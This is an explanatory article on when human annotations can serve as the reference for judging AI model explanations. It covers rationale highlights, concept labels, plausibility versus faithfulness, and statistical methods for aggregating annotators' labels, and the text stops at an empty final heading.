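# What should count as correct when human labels are the reference for explaining models

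## What human labels are asked to settle

Human labels are judgements that people attach to data so that developers can train or test an AI model. A label might be the word "rude" on an online comment, the name of a plant in a photograph, or a choice between two chatbot answers. The people who supply labels are called annotators. Some are experts in medicine or law, many are crowdworkers who do small paid tasks online, and AI systems now do some of the labelling.

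Developers usually reduce several annotators' answers to a single reference label, often by majority vote, and score the model against it. Many researchers call this label the "ground truth". *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of that phrase, observed fact and whatever labellers label. A reference label that is ground truth in the second sense can be false and still serve as the standard. Developers seldom have anything better. As Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, nobody would need annotation if the true answer were available for every item.

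Researchers also use human labels to judge explanations of models. A modern AI model turns an input into an output through a very long series of calculations, and an explanation describes how it did so. It may be a sentence, a diagram or a set of highlighted words. A rationale is the part of an input that a person or an explanation method marks as the reason for a label. Other explanations describe what happens inside the model. Activations are the numbers inside a model at one layer and position while it processes an input. A feature is a direction or unit in those activations that researchers take to stand for something, such as a striped belly in a picture of a bird.

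For most explanations, there is no independent record of the right answer. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a textbook chapter, states that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that simulated data can provide only something like it. Human labels are often used instead, but researchers disagree about when they can serve as a substitute.

### One comment, three questions

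Suppose someone asks for help on a web forum and gets the reply "Brilliant question. Did you think of it all by yourself?" Three of five annotators call the reply rude and the other two do not. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, also outputs "rude". An explanation method highlights the word "Brilliant" as the reason for the classifier's output.

Real systems do this kind of sorting. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a free service that scores comments for publishers and moderators, and defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. (The service is about to close: Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day.)

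People can use the label "rude" to answer three different questions: whether the comment is rude, whether people judge it to be rude, and what the classifier did.

Whether the comment is "rude" is more than a matter of opinion only if some fact could prove all five annotators wrong. The writer's intention might be such a fact. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three ordinary tweets of their own, and had them explain why the sarcastic one was sarcastic. Outside annotators then labelled tweets from the collection, with three annotators per tweet and the majority answer as the label. Measured against the writers' own labels, the majority labels had an F-score of 0.616, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. Sarcasm detectors that had scored up to 0.874 on earlier datasets scored at most 0.364 on this one. That drop may be partly because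 only about one tweet in six was sarcastic, but the annotators' own score shows that readers often miss what a writer meant.

Whether a comment is rude could depend on its effect on readers as well as on the writer's intention. Perspective API's definition points to the effect, and a kindly meant comment can still drive someone away. Somebody has to decide what rudeness consists of before it can be true or false that a comment is rude. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes the same kind of decision in physical science. One team trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain and got 74% accuracy. The team then regrouped the same pixels into five broader types, and a new model reached 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what somebody decides the map is for.

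If the question is what people judge, "rude" is correct when it matches the judgement of the people concerned. It correctly reports the majority view among these five annotators, though it leaves out the two who disagreed. It is unreliable as a report about readers in general, because even if only 40% of all readers would call the comment rude, five readers picked at random would still produce a majority for "rude" about 32% of the time.

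Split votes like this one are common in the middle of the scale. In *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) had five annotators rate each of thousands of online requests on a slider from very impolite to very polite. Among the least polite quarter of requests from Wikipedia editors, all five annotators chose the same side in 62% of cases. In the two middle quarters the figures were 8% and 3%. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because an average near the midpoint tends to need votes on both sides. Even so, a label that records only the majority vote leaves out the most disagreement when a comment is neither clearly rude nor clearly polite. Even full agreement would be a fact about the annotators rather than the comment. Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree because they all misread the instructions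 in the same way.

On what the classifier did, the annotators have nothing to report. The highlight on "Brilliant" is correct if that word in fact drove the output. An experimenter could swap it for "Good" and watch the classifier's score. If the score for "rude" hardly moves, but collapses once "Did you" disappears, the highlight is probably wrong, even if every annotator would have picked the same word. (One swap does not prove much, since words can act in combination.)

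All three answers can differ. The writer might have meant the comment as a clumsy compliment, most readers might take it as an insult, and the classifier's output might have depended on the question mark.

### Five uses of human labels

Researchers rely on human labels in at least five ways, and the uses do not all put the same question to the annotator.

Human labels can include the reasons for a judgment, recorded as highlighted words. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Three annotators classified each post as hate speech, offensive speech or normal speech, and a majority vote fixed the label. The paper excluded the 919 posts that all three labeled differently. For hateful and offensive posts, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, on average between five and six per post. These highlights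 then served as the standard for comparison with the words that mattered to a model, as estimated by an explanation method called LIME. In one example, several models gave the correct label while relying on different words. Another model gave weight to many of the words that people had highlighted and still got the label wrong.

Concept labels are used in a similar way for features inside a model. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs that annotators had marked for 312 attributes of colour, shape and pattern. They split the activations of two image models into features with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express activations so that only a few features are active at a time. A feature matched an attribute if it was active on the photographs marked with that attribute. Such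 a match could be due to the background or to other traits that occur with the attribute, so the researchers also edited photographs to change a single attribute and checked whether the matched features responded. They often did, but in one type of autoencoder, larger versions matched the labels better while responding worse to the edits.

People also rate explanations directly. *CausalXRL* (2026) showed participants diagrams of causes and effects behind the moves of AI agents in a game, then asked how far they agreed that the explanations helped them understand the agents (average 4.63), satisfied them (4.50) and contained enough information (4.38). It treats these averages as a sign that the explanations were highly effective. The ratings measure how participants felt about the diagrams, not whether the diagrams described the agents correctly, which a satisfied participant may be unable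 to tell.

Preferences are a fourth kind of label. An annotator compares two or more answers from a chatbot and picks the best, and developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores another model's outputs during that model's training. Each choice is a personal judgement, so it matters a good deal who the annotators are. Högberg and colleagues recall that the team that first aligned GPT-3 in this way employed 40 contractors and warned that they did not represent everyone the model would affect.

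Finally, labels serve as answer keys for benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset whose labels come from a field guide. The guide listed some mushrooms as of unknown edibility. The dataset's creators labeled these poisonous, a sensible precaution for anyone who might eat them, but kept no record of which ones they were. A model that correctly identifies one of them as edible is therefore scored as wrong.

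Reference labels decided by vote have the same weakness. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested a model on 1,922 HateXplain posts and counted 597 apparent errors. Two researchers with experience of hate speech detection reviewed these errors and found problems with the reference label in 335. This suggests that many of the apparent errors were doubtful, although the reviewers' assessment is itself a human judgement. The figure cannot give an error rate for the whole dataset, because they reviewed only posts where the model's prediction differed from the reference label.

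### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness more cautiously, as accuracy about something an experimenter can at least observe, the model's behaviour for a particular input.

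In the forum example, the highlight on "Brilliant" is plausible because the sarcasm depends on that word, but it is faithful only if the classifier relied on the word. If the classifier relied on the question mark instead, a highlight on the question mark would be faithful, though most readers would think it absurd. A developer might want that explanation because it shows that the classifier has learned the wrong thing.

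An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then produces a sentence for each of the model's decisions. The generator learns what human explanations sound like, but nothing in its training ties its sentences to the model's calculations. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake review detection, participants found explanations in words clearer and more convincing than highlighted words, which struck them as arbitrary. Changing the format can thus make an explanation more persuasive without making it more accurate about the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that language models' fluent explanations can hide a reliance on spurious patterns.

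Plausibility and faithfulness can also differ when measured. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, trained several versions of hate speech classifiers on the HateXplain data. They measured plausibility by how much the words a classifier weighted most overlapped with the words annotators had highlighted. As one measure of faithfulness, they deleted the classifier's top-weighted words and recorded how far its confidence fell, with a larger fall indicating greater faithfulness. Confidence fell by 0.380 for the version with the highest overlap score, 0.557. It fell by 0.479, the most among the versions they list, for a version with an overlap score of 0.141. The comparison is rough because different classifiers may react differently to any deletion, but agreement with annotators was a poor guide to which words a classifier needed.

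Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. A similar problem arises in lending, where American creditors must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring the actual reasons for the decision, not merely plausible ones.

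Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality. They argue that people cannot recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human reference labels don't help either, because they bias the test towards what the model should have done, and wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones. Users' improved performance on a task is also weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, but would learn nothing about how the model decides.

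Researchers can partly avoid this problem by building the reference into artificial data, for example by planting a trigger in the input and letting it decide the label. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes these references, which can test faithfulness, from human judgements, which test plausibility. Even with artificial data, researchers must assume that a model with accurate predictions uses the intended clue and not another.

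### The main views

There are five competing views of what should count as correct. In the oldest, an explanation is correct if it matches the reasons people give. In a second, labels are imperfect measurements of a single truth, and better measurement can bring them closer to it. Others hold that the reference should include disagreement, so a three-to-two vote should be recorded as three to two. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical framework that allows for either one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator.

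In the remaining two views, correctness depends on the model's behaviour. In the first, a correct explanation lets someone predict the model's output, a property known as simulatability. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this test to language models' explanations of their own behaviour. In the second view, explanations are tested by intervention. When an experimenter changes the word or feature that a correct explanation names, the output changes as the explanation implies.

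## The view that a correct explanation gives the reasons people give

On the oldest of the five views, an explanation is correct when it gives the reasons a competent person would give for the same answer. Few researchers state the view so plainly, but many follow it in practice by having people mark their reasons and then scoring explanations against the marks. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* that the words people highlighted for HateXplain could serve as ground-truth explanations.

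### The case for human reasons

People usually explain a decision to someone for a purpose. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, point out that clinicians often disagree about treatment and share their justifications to settle on a plan. A model's prediction can contribute to that discussion only if it comes with reasons that clinicians can weigh. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) warns against mistaking a plausible reason for the source of a decision, but it still grants that explanation has a social and communicative role.

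The need is greater when someone contests the decision. Suppose a moderator removes the "Brilliant question" reply because a classifier called it rude. The writer could hardly accept the question mark as grounds for removal, even if the classifier relied on it. A highlight on "all by yourself" at least shows the writer words that people might call rude. Mathew and colleagues cite the "right to explanation" in European data protection law as one motive for work like theirs.

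Human reasons can also expose a model's reliance on an accidental cue. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) recounts the case of a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would return to hospital. The model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had given patients with asthma better care, so they did well in the data. A doctor who saw this rule would object to it without knowing how the model worked.

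This is the strongest argument for the view because it holds even if models don't reason like people, as long as a departure from expert reasons is worth checking. But it depends on the explanation showing the rule the model used. An explanation that left out asthma would have matched the doctors' reasons better but hidden the danger.

### How annotators mark their reasons

Mathew and colleagues trace the practice to 2007, when Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko had annotators highlight the text that supported their labels and used the highlights to improve a sentiment classifier. Later projects differ in who chooses the label. In *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), Shen, Wang and colleagues hid one word in each sentence, told annotators what it was, and had them mark the words that supported it. The marked words had to be enough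 for a person to find the hidden word, and none could be superfluous. Because everyone justifies the same word, their marks are easy to compare, but annotators may have to justify a word they would not have chosen.

HateXplain's annotators chose their own labels but did not always justify them. Once the majority had called a post hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted words that could justify that label. Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original annotators to do this, so some highlights may come from people who never chose the label. Having people justify only labels they chose freely would not fully solve the problem either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* cites evidence that people produce convincing reasons even for choices whose outcomes an experimenter has secretly manipulated.

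The instructions given to annotators also affect which words they highlight. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, each pair already had a label for whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Annotators had to highlight words in both sentences of a contradictory pair, but only in the second sentence of a pair labelled as neither. The position of the highlights therefore reveals part of the answer. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, found that a model trained partly on the highlighted words alone could label such pairs with nearly 100% accuracy, and they suspect this is the reason.

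Another choice is whether annotators mark enough evidence or all of it. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets with human rationales. In one of them, a set of movie reviews, the original marks covered 7% to 9% of the text. When they had annotators mark all the evidence in a sample of 50 reviews, the marks covered 19%. Scoring against the sparser marks penalizes a method for finding real evidence that the annotators left unmarked.

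### Scoring a highlight

The earlier forum reply was "Brilliant question. Did you think of it all by yourself?" A person marks the three words "all by yourself". An explanation method marks the four words "of it all by", two of which the person also marked.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2 of the 4 words that the method marked | 0.50 |
| Recall | 2 of the 3 words that the person marked | 0.67 |
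| F1 | 2 × 0.50 × 0.67 ÷ (0.50 + 0.67) | 0.57 |
| Intersection over union | 2 shared words ÷ 5 words that either marked | 0.40 |

ERASER counts two passages as a match if their intersection over union is above 0.5. The method's highlight therefore counts as a miss, despite an F1 of 0.57. If the highlight moved one word to the right, to "it all by yourself", the value would be 0.75 and it would count as a match. ERASER then computes a further F1 score from the matches and misses. For methods that give every word a weight, it uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which it computes by lowering the cut-off step by step and recording precision and recall each time. This measure rewards methods that rank the human-marked words near the top.

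These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Someone who marked four of the reply's ten words at random would get an average F1 of about 0.34. DeYoung and colleagues include random rankings for this reason. On a set of commonsense questions, a random ranking had an area of 0.594, while three real methods had areas of 0.544 to 0.606. On the movie reviews, the best method's area was 0.417, clearly better than the 0.259 for chance. People also don't fully agree with each other. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators had an average F1 of 0.617 against the majority's marks, though each person's own marks had helped to form that majority.

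HateXplain adopts the ERASER scores and treats a model's five highest-weighted words as its rationale. The best word-level F1, 0.506, came from a small network that labelled 62.9% of posts correctly. The most accurate model, a version of the language model BERT, labelled 69.8% correctly. Its F1 was 0.452 when the researchers took the words from LIME and 0.411 when they took them from the model's attention (the weights it assigns to words), so the score depends on both the model and the explanation method.

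These scores remain in use. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, presents them as ways to measure plausibility, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes agreement with human highlights as a common proxy for plausibility. The scores suit highlights better than free text. Yang and colleagues note that free-text explanations have no such ground truth, and look instead at whether people can predict the model's behaviour from them.

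### Concepts that people can name

Researchers apply the same idea inside the model, using human concepts instead of highlighted words. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) define interpretability as alignment with a set of concepts that people understand. They combined image collections with labels for more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, most of them outlined pixel by pixel. For each unit in an image model, they found the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared these with the labelled regions for every concept. They named the unit after the best-matching concept if the intersection over union was above 0.04. This threshold is far lower than ERASER's, but they report that other thresholds changed the number of named units without changing how the networks ranked.

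Raters then checked the names. Among late-layer units that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the dataset had too few suitable colours and textures. A unit that tracks an understandable concept will score badly if nobody has labelled that concept.

Bau and colleagues also mixed the units' activations using a rotation, which kept all the information the network needed for its task. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. A network can therefore be equally accurate with or without units that correspond to human concepts, so its accuracy doesn't show whether people will recognise what is inside it.

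Current work uses the same kind of score for sparse autoencoders. Klotz and colleagues call human concept labels a "scalable proxy for human judgment". *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) compares the image regions where a feature is active with the labelled regions for a concept. It also divides each feature's F1 by the F1 of a simple classifier trained on the same activations. This corrects for concepts that the model's activations do not contain, which no feature could match.

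Other researchers build the concepts in from the start. The models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) first predict concepts that people specified, then use only those predictions to grade knee arthritis or identify a bird. A user can correct a mistaken concept and see how the answer changes. *AlignSAE* (2025) adds concept labels to the training of a sparse autoencoder so that each concept gets its own feature. Without the labels, a single concept was spread over hundreds or thousands of features.

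Models now supply some of these labels, and in some projects people mainly check the standard that the models apply. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that annotating concepts takes a lot of expert work, and that the language models now doing some of it make errors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an automated system that annotated 1.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with over 33,000 concepts. Its developers ran a study to check that the concepts were meaningful to people. *CBX-Bench* (2026) scores concept explanations with a panel of AI models that its developers validated against human preferences.

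### Training models to use human reasons

If a mismatch with human reasons can reveal a bad cue, developers can also try to train the cue away. Ross and colleagues call a model right for the right reasons if its rules generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem. In their method, an expert marks the parts of an input that should not matter. The researchers then measure the gradient at each marked part, meaning how strongly the model's output responds to a small change there. Training minimises

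label error + λ × (sum of squared gradients at the marked parts)

together with a standard penalty on large weights. The number λ sets how much the reasons count, and Ross and colleagues chose it so that both terms were of similar size. They penalise irrelevant parts and do not reward relevant ones, because a model that is sure of its answer may respond little to a small change even in something important.

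The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly, but only 55% of the test images. Once the researchers had marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on normal digits.

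In another experiment, two rules fit the image labels equally well. The network always learned the rule about the corner pixels until the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, and then it learned the other. The "right" reason therefore depended only on the researchers' annotation.

Both experiments used cues that the researchers had planted. The gains are smaller with ordinary text. Carton and colleagues report that training on human rationales has generally not improved accuracy much. These rationales do contain useful information. On a reading comprehension test, BERT answered 68% of questions correctly from the full passages and 74% from the sentences that people had marked. But about a quarter of its errors with the marked sentences were on questions it answered correctly with the whole passage. Carton and colleagues improved accuracy by 3% on this test and by 0.4% on e-SNLI,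 through changes that included concentrating on the more useful rationales and penalising missed words more than extra ones.

Training on human reasons does not always bring a model's highlights closer to them. Mathew and colleagues trained two models to focus their attention on the words that annotators had highlighted. The small network's F1 against the annotators' highlights rose from 0.369 to 0.506, while BERT's fell from 0.497 to 0.411. Both models became slightly more accurate and got better at telling abusive posts from normal ones that mention the same community. A developer might value that last improvement even if F1 falls.

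### What readers assume about a highlight

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that anyone who sees highlighted words will infer an intention behind them. A reader may take the highlight as a summary, assuming that the model first picked out the important words and then decided from those alone. Or they may take it as evidence the model selected to support a decision it had already made. The difference matters in a dispute because only a summary implies that the other words did not affect the decision.

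Some systems that seem to guarantee a summary have two components. A selector picks words from the text, and a predictor gives the answer from those words alone. Researchers commonly call the selected words, or highlights, faithful because the predictor uses nothing else. But the selector processes the whole text and may in effect determine the answer before the predictor runs.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is "disappointed" that it is so short. A system wrongly labels the review negative because it has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and it would change the label if the film were about Hawaii. But the selector, which highlights words as the explanation, was trained on human rationales. People avoid giving a country's name as a reason for dislike, so the selector highlights "disappointed" instead. Training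 on human rationales has made the explanation more acceptable and hidden the system's prejudice.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether highlights could encode a system's decision in a way no reader would notice. They trained classifiers to guess that decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On one set of movie reviews, a classifier guessed correctly 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This does not prove that the predictor used the positions as a code, but nothing in the system's design prevents it.

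They propose that the model decide from the full text, that a selector then choose a highlight, and that the system check whether the model gives the same answer from the highlighted words alone. Readers can then safely take the highlight as evidence. They do not conclude that highlights should look more like human ones, since a user wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it. On this account, a highlight means what people take it to mean, and it is correct if the model behaves that way. The highlight "disappointed" could pass the check if the model also labelled that word alone as negative, but a reader who took it for the whole reason would still be wrong.

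## The view that labels are imperfect readings of one truth

A second view is that each item has one correct label, which annotators report with some error. The researcher's job is to infer that label from their reports, which *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) describes as the primary goal of combining labels from a crowd. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) observes that the assumption of a single true label has long dominated machine learning, but argues against taking it for granted.

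This view applies to the first of the three questions about the forum reply, whether it is rude. It also matters for explanations, because if annotators overlooked the striped bellies in some bird photographs, a feature that correctly responds to the stripes will seem wrong.

Chew and colleagues take the basic model from survey research, where an observed answer is the true value plus an error. Some of the error comes from items that are hard for everyone, some from annotators' lasting habits, and some from temporary causes such as tiredness. They fitted such a model to four annotators' labels for 500 sentence pairs. Differences between items mattered most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on a log-odds scale, against 0.30 for differences between annotators. But they counted every label that differed from the consensus as an error, so these figures depend on the consensus being right.

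### Facts behind the labels

The view is strongest in medicine. Whether a lump is cancerous doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the scan, and a biopsy can usually settle the question. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) explain in *Learning From Crowds* that biopsies are expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous, so developers often train diagnostic software on radiologists' opinions instead.

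Four radiologists rated 75 breast lesions from 1 to 5 on MRI scans, and biopsies showed that 28 of the lesions were malignant. The majority rating was 4 or 5, the levels for suspicious findings, for 20 of the malignant lesions. A method that estimated each radiologist's accuracy and also used measurements of the lesions rated 24 of them at those levels, with one more false alarm. If "correct" meant only what most radiologists say, the method's ratings of the four additional cancers would count as mistakes.

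Confirmed cases are scarce, however. *NodMAISI* (2025) uses 677 nodules from LIDC-IDRI, a large public collection of lung scans. Their labels are based on radiologists' suspicion and were not confirmed with tissue, yet researchers widely use them as a benchmark. *Beyond Size and Growth* (2025) found only 77 cancers in the collection with a biopsy or surgical result. For other nodules, it used the median of the radiologists' ratings from 1 to 5 and dropped those with a median of 3, which removed many of the hardest cases.

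### Agreement beyond chance

Without a biopsy or its equivalent, developers usually check whether annotators agree. Raw agreement can flatter them, because two people who call nearly everything polite will agree most of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call 20% of comments rude and agree on 85% of all comments. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "rude" for 4% of comments (0.2 × 0.2) and "not rude" for 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so they would have agreed on 68% by chance. Their actual agreement is 17 percentage points higher, out of a possible 32, which gives a kappa of 0.53 (0.17 ÷ 0.32).

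Kappa also depends on the mix of items, as Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*. Two annotators who are each right about 90% of comments, and who err independently, will agree on 82% of them. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the comments are rude but only 0.25 if 5% are. A low kappa on a forum where few people are rude may therefore be weak evidence about the annotators' accuracy.

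Kappa can also be high when the labels are wrong. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) note in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing. On a yes/no task, two people who always gave the wrong answer would have a perfect kappa.

Researchers who study measurement therefore separate reliability from validity. Measurements are reliable if repeating them gives the same result, and valid if they capture what they are meant to capture. Annotators who marked a comment as rude whenever it contained a swear word would be extremely reliable, but they would label the sarcastic "Did you think of it all by yourself?" as polite. Kappa measures reliability, so a developer who reports it as evidence that the labels are true needs further argument.

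### Estimating the errors and the truth together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate how often each observer errs when nobody knows the true answers. One of their examples had five anaesthetists rate the same patients' fitness for surgery. With the true answers, it would be easy to work out each anaesthetist's error rates, and with the error rates, it would be easy to infer the likely answers. Their method estimates each from the other in turn. For yes/no labels it goes as follows:

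1. Give each item a provisional probability of being a "yes", equal to the share of annotators who said yes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct and estimate two rates for each annotator: how often they say yes when the answer is yes, and how often they say no when it is no. An item with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a yes and 0.3 of a no. Estimate the overall share of yes items as well.
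3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The third step can overturn a majority. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time says yes, while two who are right 60% of the time say no. If the true answer is yes, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the true answer is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With even prior odds, the probability of yes is 0.144 ÷ (0.144 + 0.036), or 0.80. The result also depends on the prior. If only one item in ten were a yes, the same votes would give a probability of 0.31.

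With more than two categories, the method uses a table for each annotator showing how often they give each label to items of each true category. This lets it correct for bias as well as carelessness. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that someone who always answers a yes/no question wrongly is as informative as someone who is always right, once the table shows this pattern. An annotator who says yes 90% of the time regardless of the item provides no information about the true answer.

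Dawid and Skene's method does well when researchers can check it. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose error rates differed between two categories. With three labels per item, the method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting. *BayesPath* (2026) applied an adapted version of the method to an AI system that identifies tissue on microscope slides. Without using any true labels, it recovered the system's main confusions, such as classifying heart as muscle.

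Passonneau and Carpenter used this method to show that a dataset can still be usable when annotators agree poorly. They had crowdworkers label which dictionary sense of a word each sentence used, with up to 25 labels per sentence. Trained annotators had agreed poorly on the verb "help", scoring 0.26 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. From the crowdworkers' labels, the method assigned a sense with at least 99% probability in 81% of sentences. Those probabilities depend on the model's assumptions, and there was no independent record of the right senses to check them against.

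### Asking a better judge

Another way to settle disagreement is adjudication, where a further expert decides the disputed items. Raykar and colleagues mention that when radiologists split evenly, an adjudicator or "super-expert" often makes the final decision, or a coin toss does if there is no adjudicator. *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021) reports that, for the lung scan collection, each radiologist reviewed their own marks alongside colleagues' anonymised ones and could change their own, but nobody had to reach a consensus.

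Adjudication can catch slips and oversights, such as a nodule that one reader failed to see, but it still requires trusting someone. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right, because any mistake the senior makes then counts against the others. If the expert who supplied the reference was wrong 10% of the time, a perfect new test would seem to be wrong 10% of the time. Discussion also makes readers' agreement weaker evidence, because they have seen each other's marks instead of working alone.

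### Two tests and two populations

In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that researchers can sometimes measure a test's accuracy without a trusted reference. A test has a sensitivity, the share of ill people it detects, and a specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Two tests have four such rates, all unknown, and the share of people who are ill is a fifth unknown. Giving both tests to one population produces four counts (both positive, both negative, and two kinds of split result), but only three are free to vary once the total is fixed, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

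Adding a second population, with a different rate of illness, brings one more unknown and three more free counts. There are now six of each, and the equations have a solution. For instance, the share of a population that tests positive on both is

Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

where Se and Sp are the tests' sensitivities and specificities and p is the share who are ill. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists what the method takes for granted: the rate of illness differs between the populations, each test is equally accurate in both, and the tests err independently. A developer could do the same with two annotators and comments from two forums, one friendlier than the other, provided the annotators were equally good at judging both.

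Three observers are enough with a single population, because there are then seven unknowns and seven free counts. Walter and Irwig describe three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The estimates suggested that the first and third missed about a quarter of true cases (23.5% and 25.1%) and the second missed 35.6%. The second radiologist may have been the weakest of the three, but Walter and Irwig add that this radiologist may have been using different diagnostic strategies, and that the results would also fit a case where the other two tended to make the same errors. With seven counts and seven unknowns, there are no extra counts to test which explanation is right.

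### When annotators share a mistake

Both methods assume that errors are independent once the truth is fixed. If a comment is in fact polite, one annotator should be no more likely to call it rude when another has done so. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) explains that, for people who label texts, this means errors must come from pure mistakes or inattention, not from biases tied to what the texts say.

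Raykar and colleagues concede that the assumption of independent errors is "not true in general", since almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer. Walter and Irwig expect clinicians with similar training to misjudge the same patients. Clinicians who share errors then look more accurate than they are, because the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are right. An observer who does not share those errors can wrongly look less skilled.

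In a hypothetical case, annotators A and B both believe that any swearing is rude, even between friends. Annotator C disagrees and labels every comment correctly.

| Comments | Truth | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 insults | rude | rude | rude |
| 200 friendly comments with swearing | not rude | rude | not rude |
| 500 other comments | not rude | not rude | not rude |

A and B have a kappa of 1 with each other and 0.6 with C. Dawid and Skene's method starts from the votes, so it initially treats the 200 friendly comments as probably rude, and each round strengthens the error. It ends by rating A and B as flawless and C as missing 40% of rude comments. This explanation also fits the labels perfectly. The true explanation fits worse because the method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, which makes it unlikely that A and B would keep making the same ones.

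Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan proved a similar result for large groups in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026). They studied LLM judges, which are language models that grade answers in place of people and often share training data and weaknesses. In one of their cases, every judge is right more often than not, but the judges tend to be wrong together on some items. A method that assumes the judges are independent then keeps making errors at a fixed rate, however many judges are added.

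### Finding independent evidence

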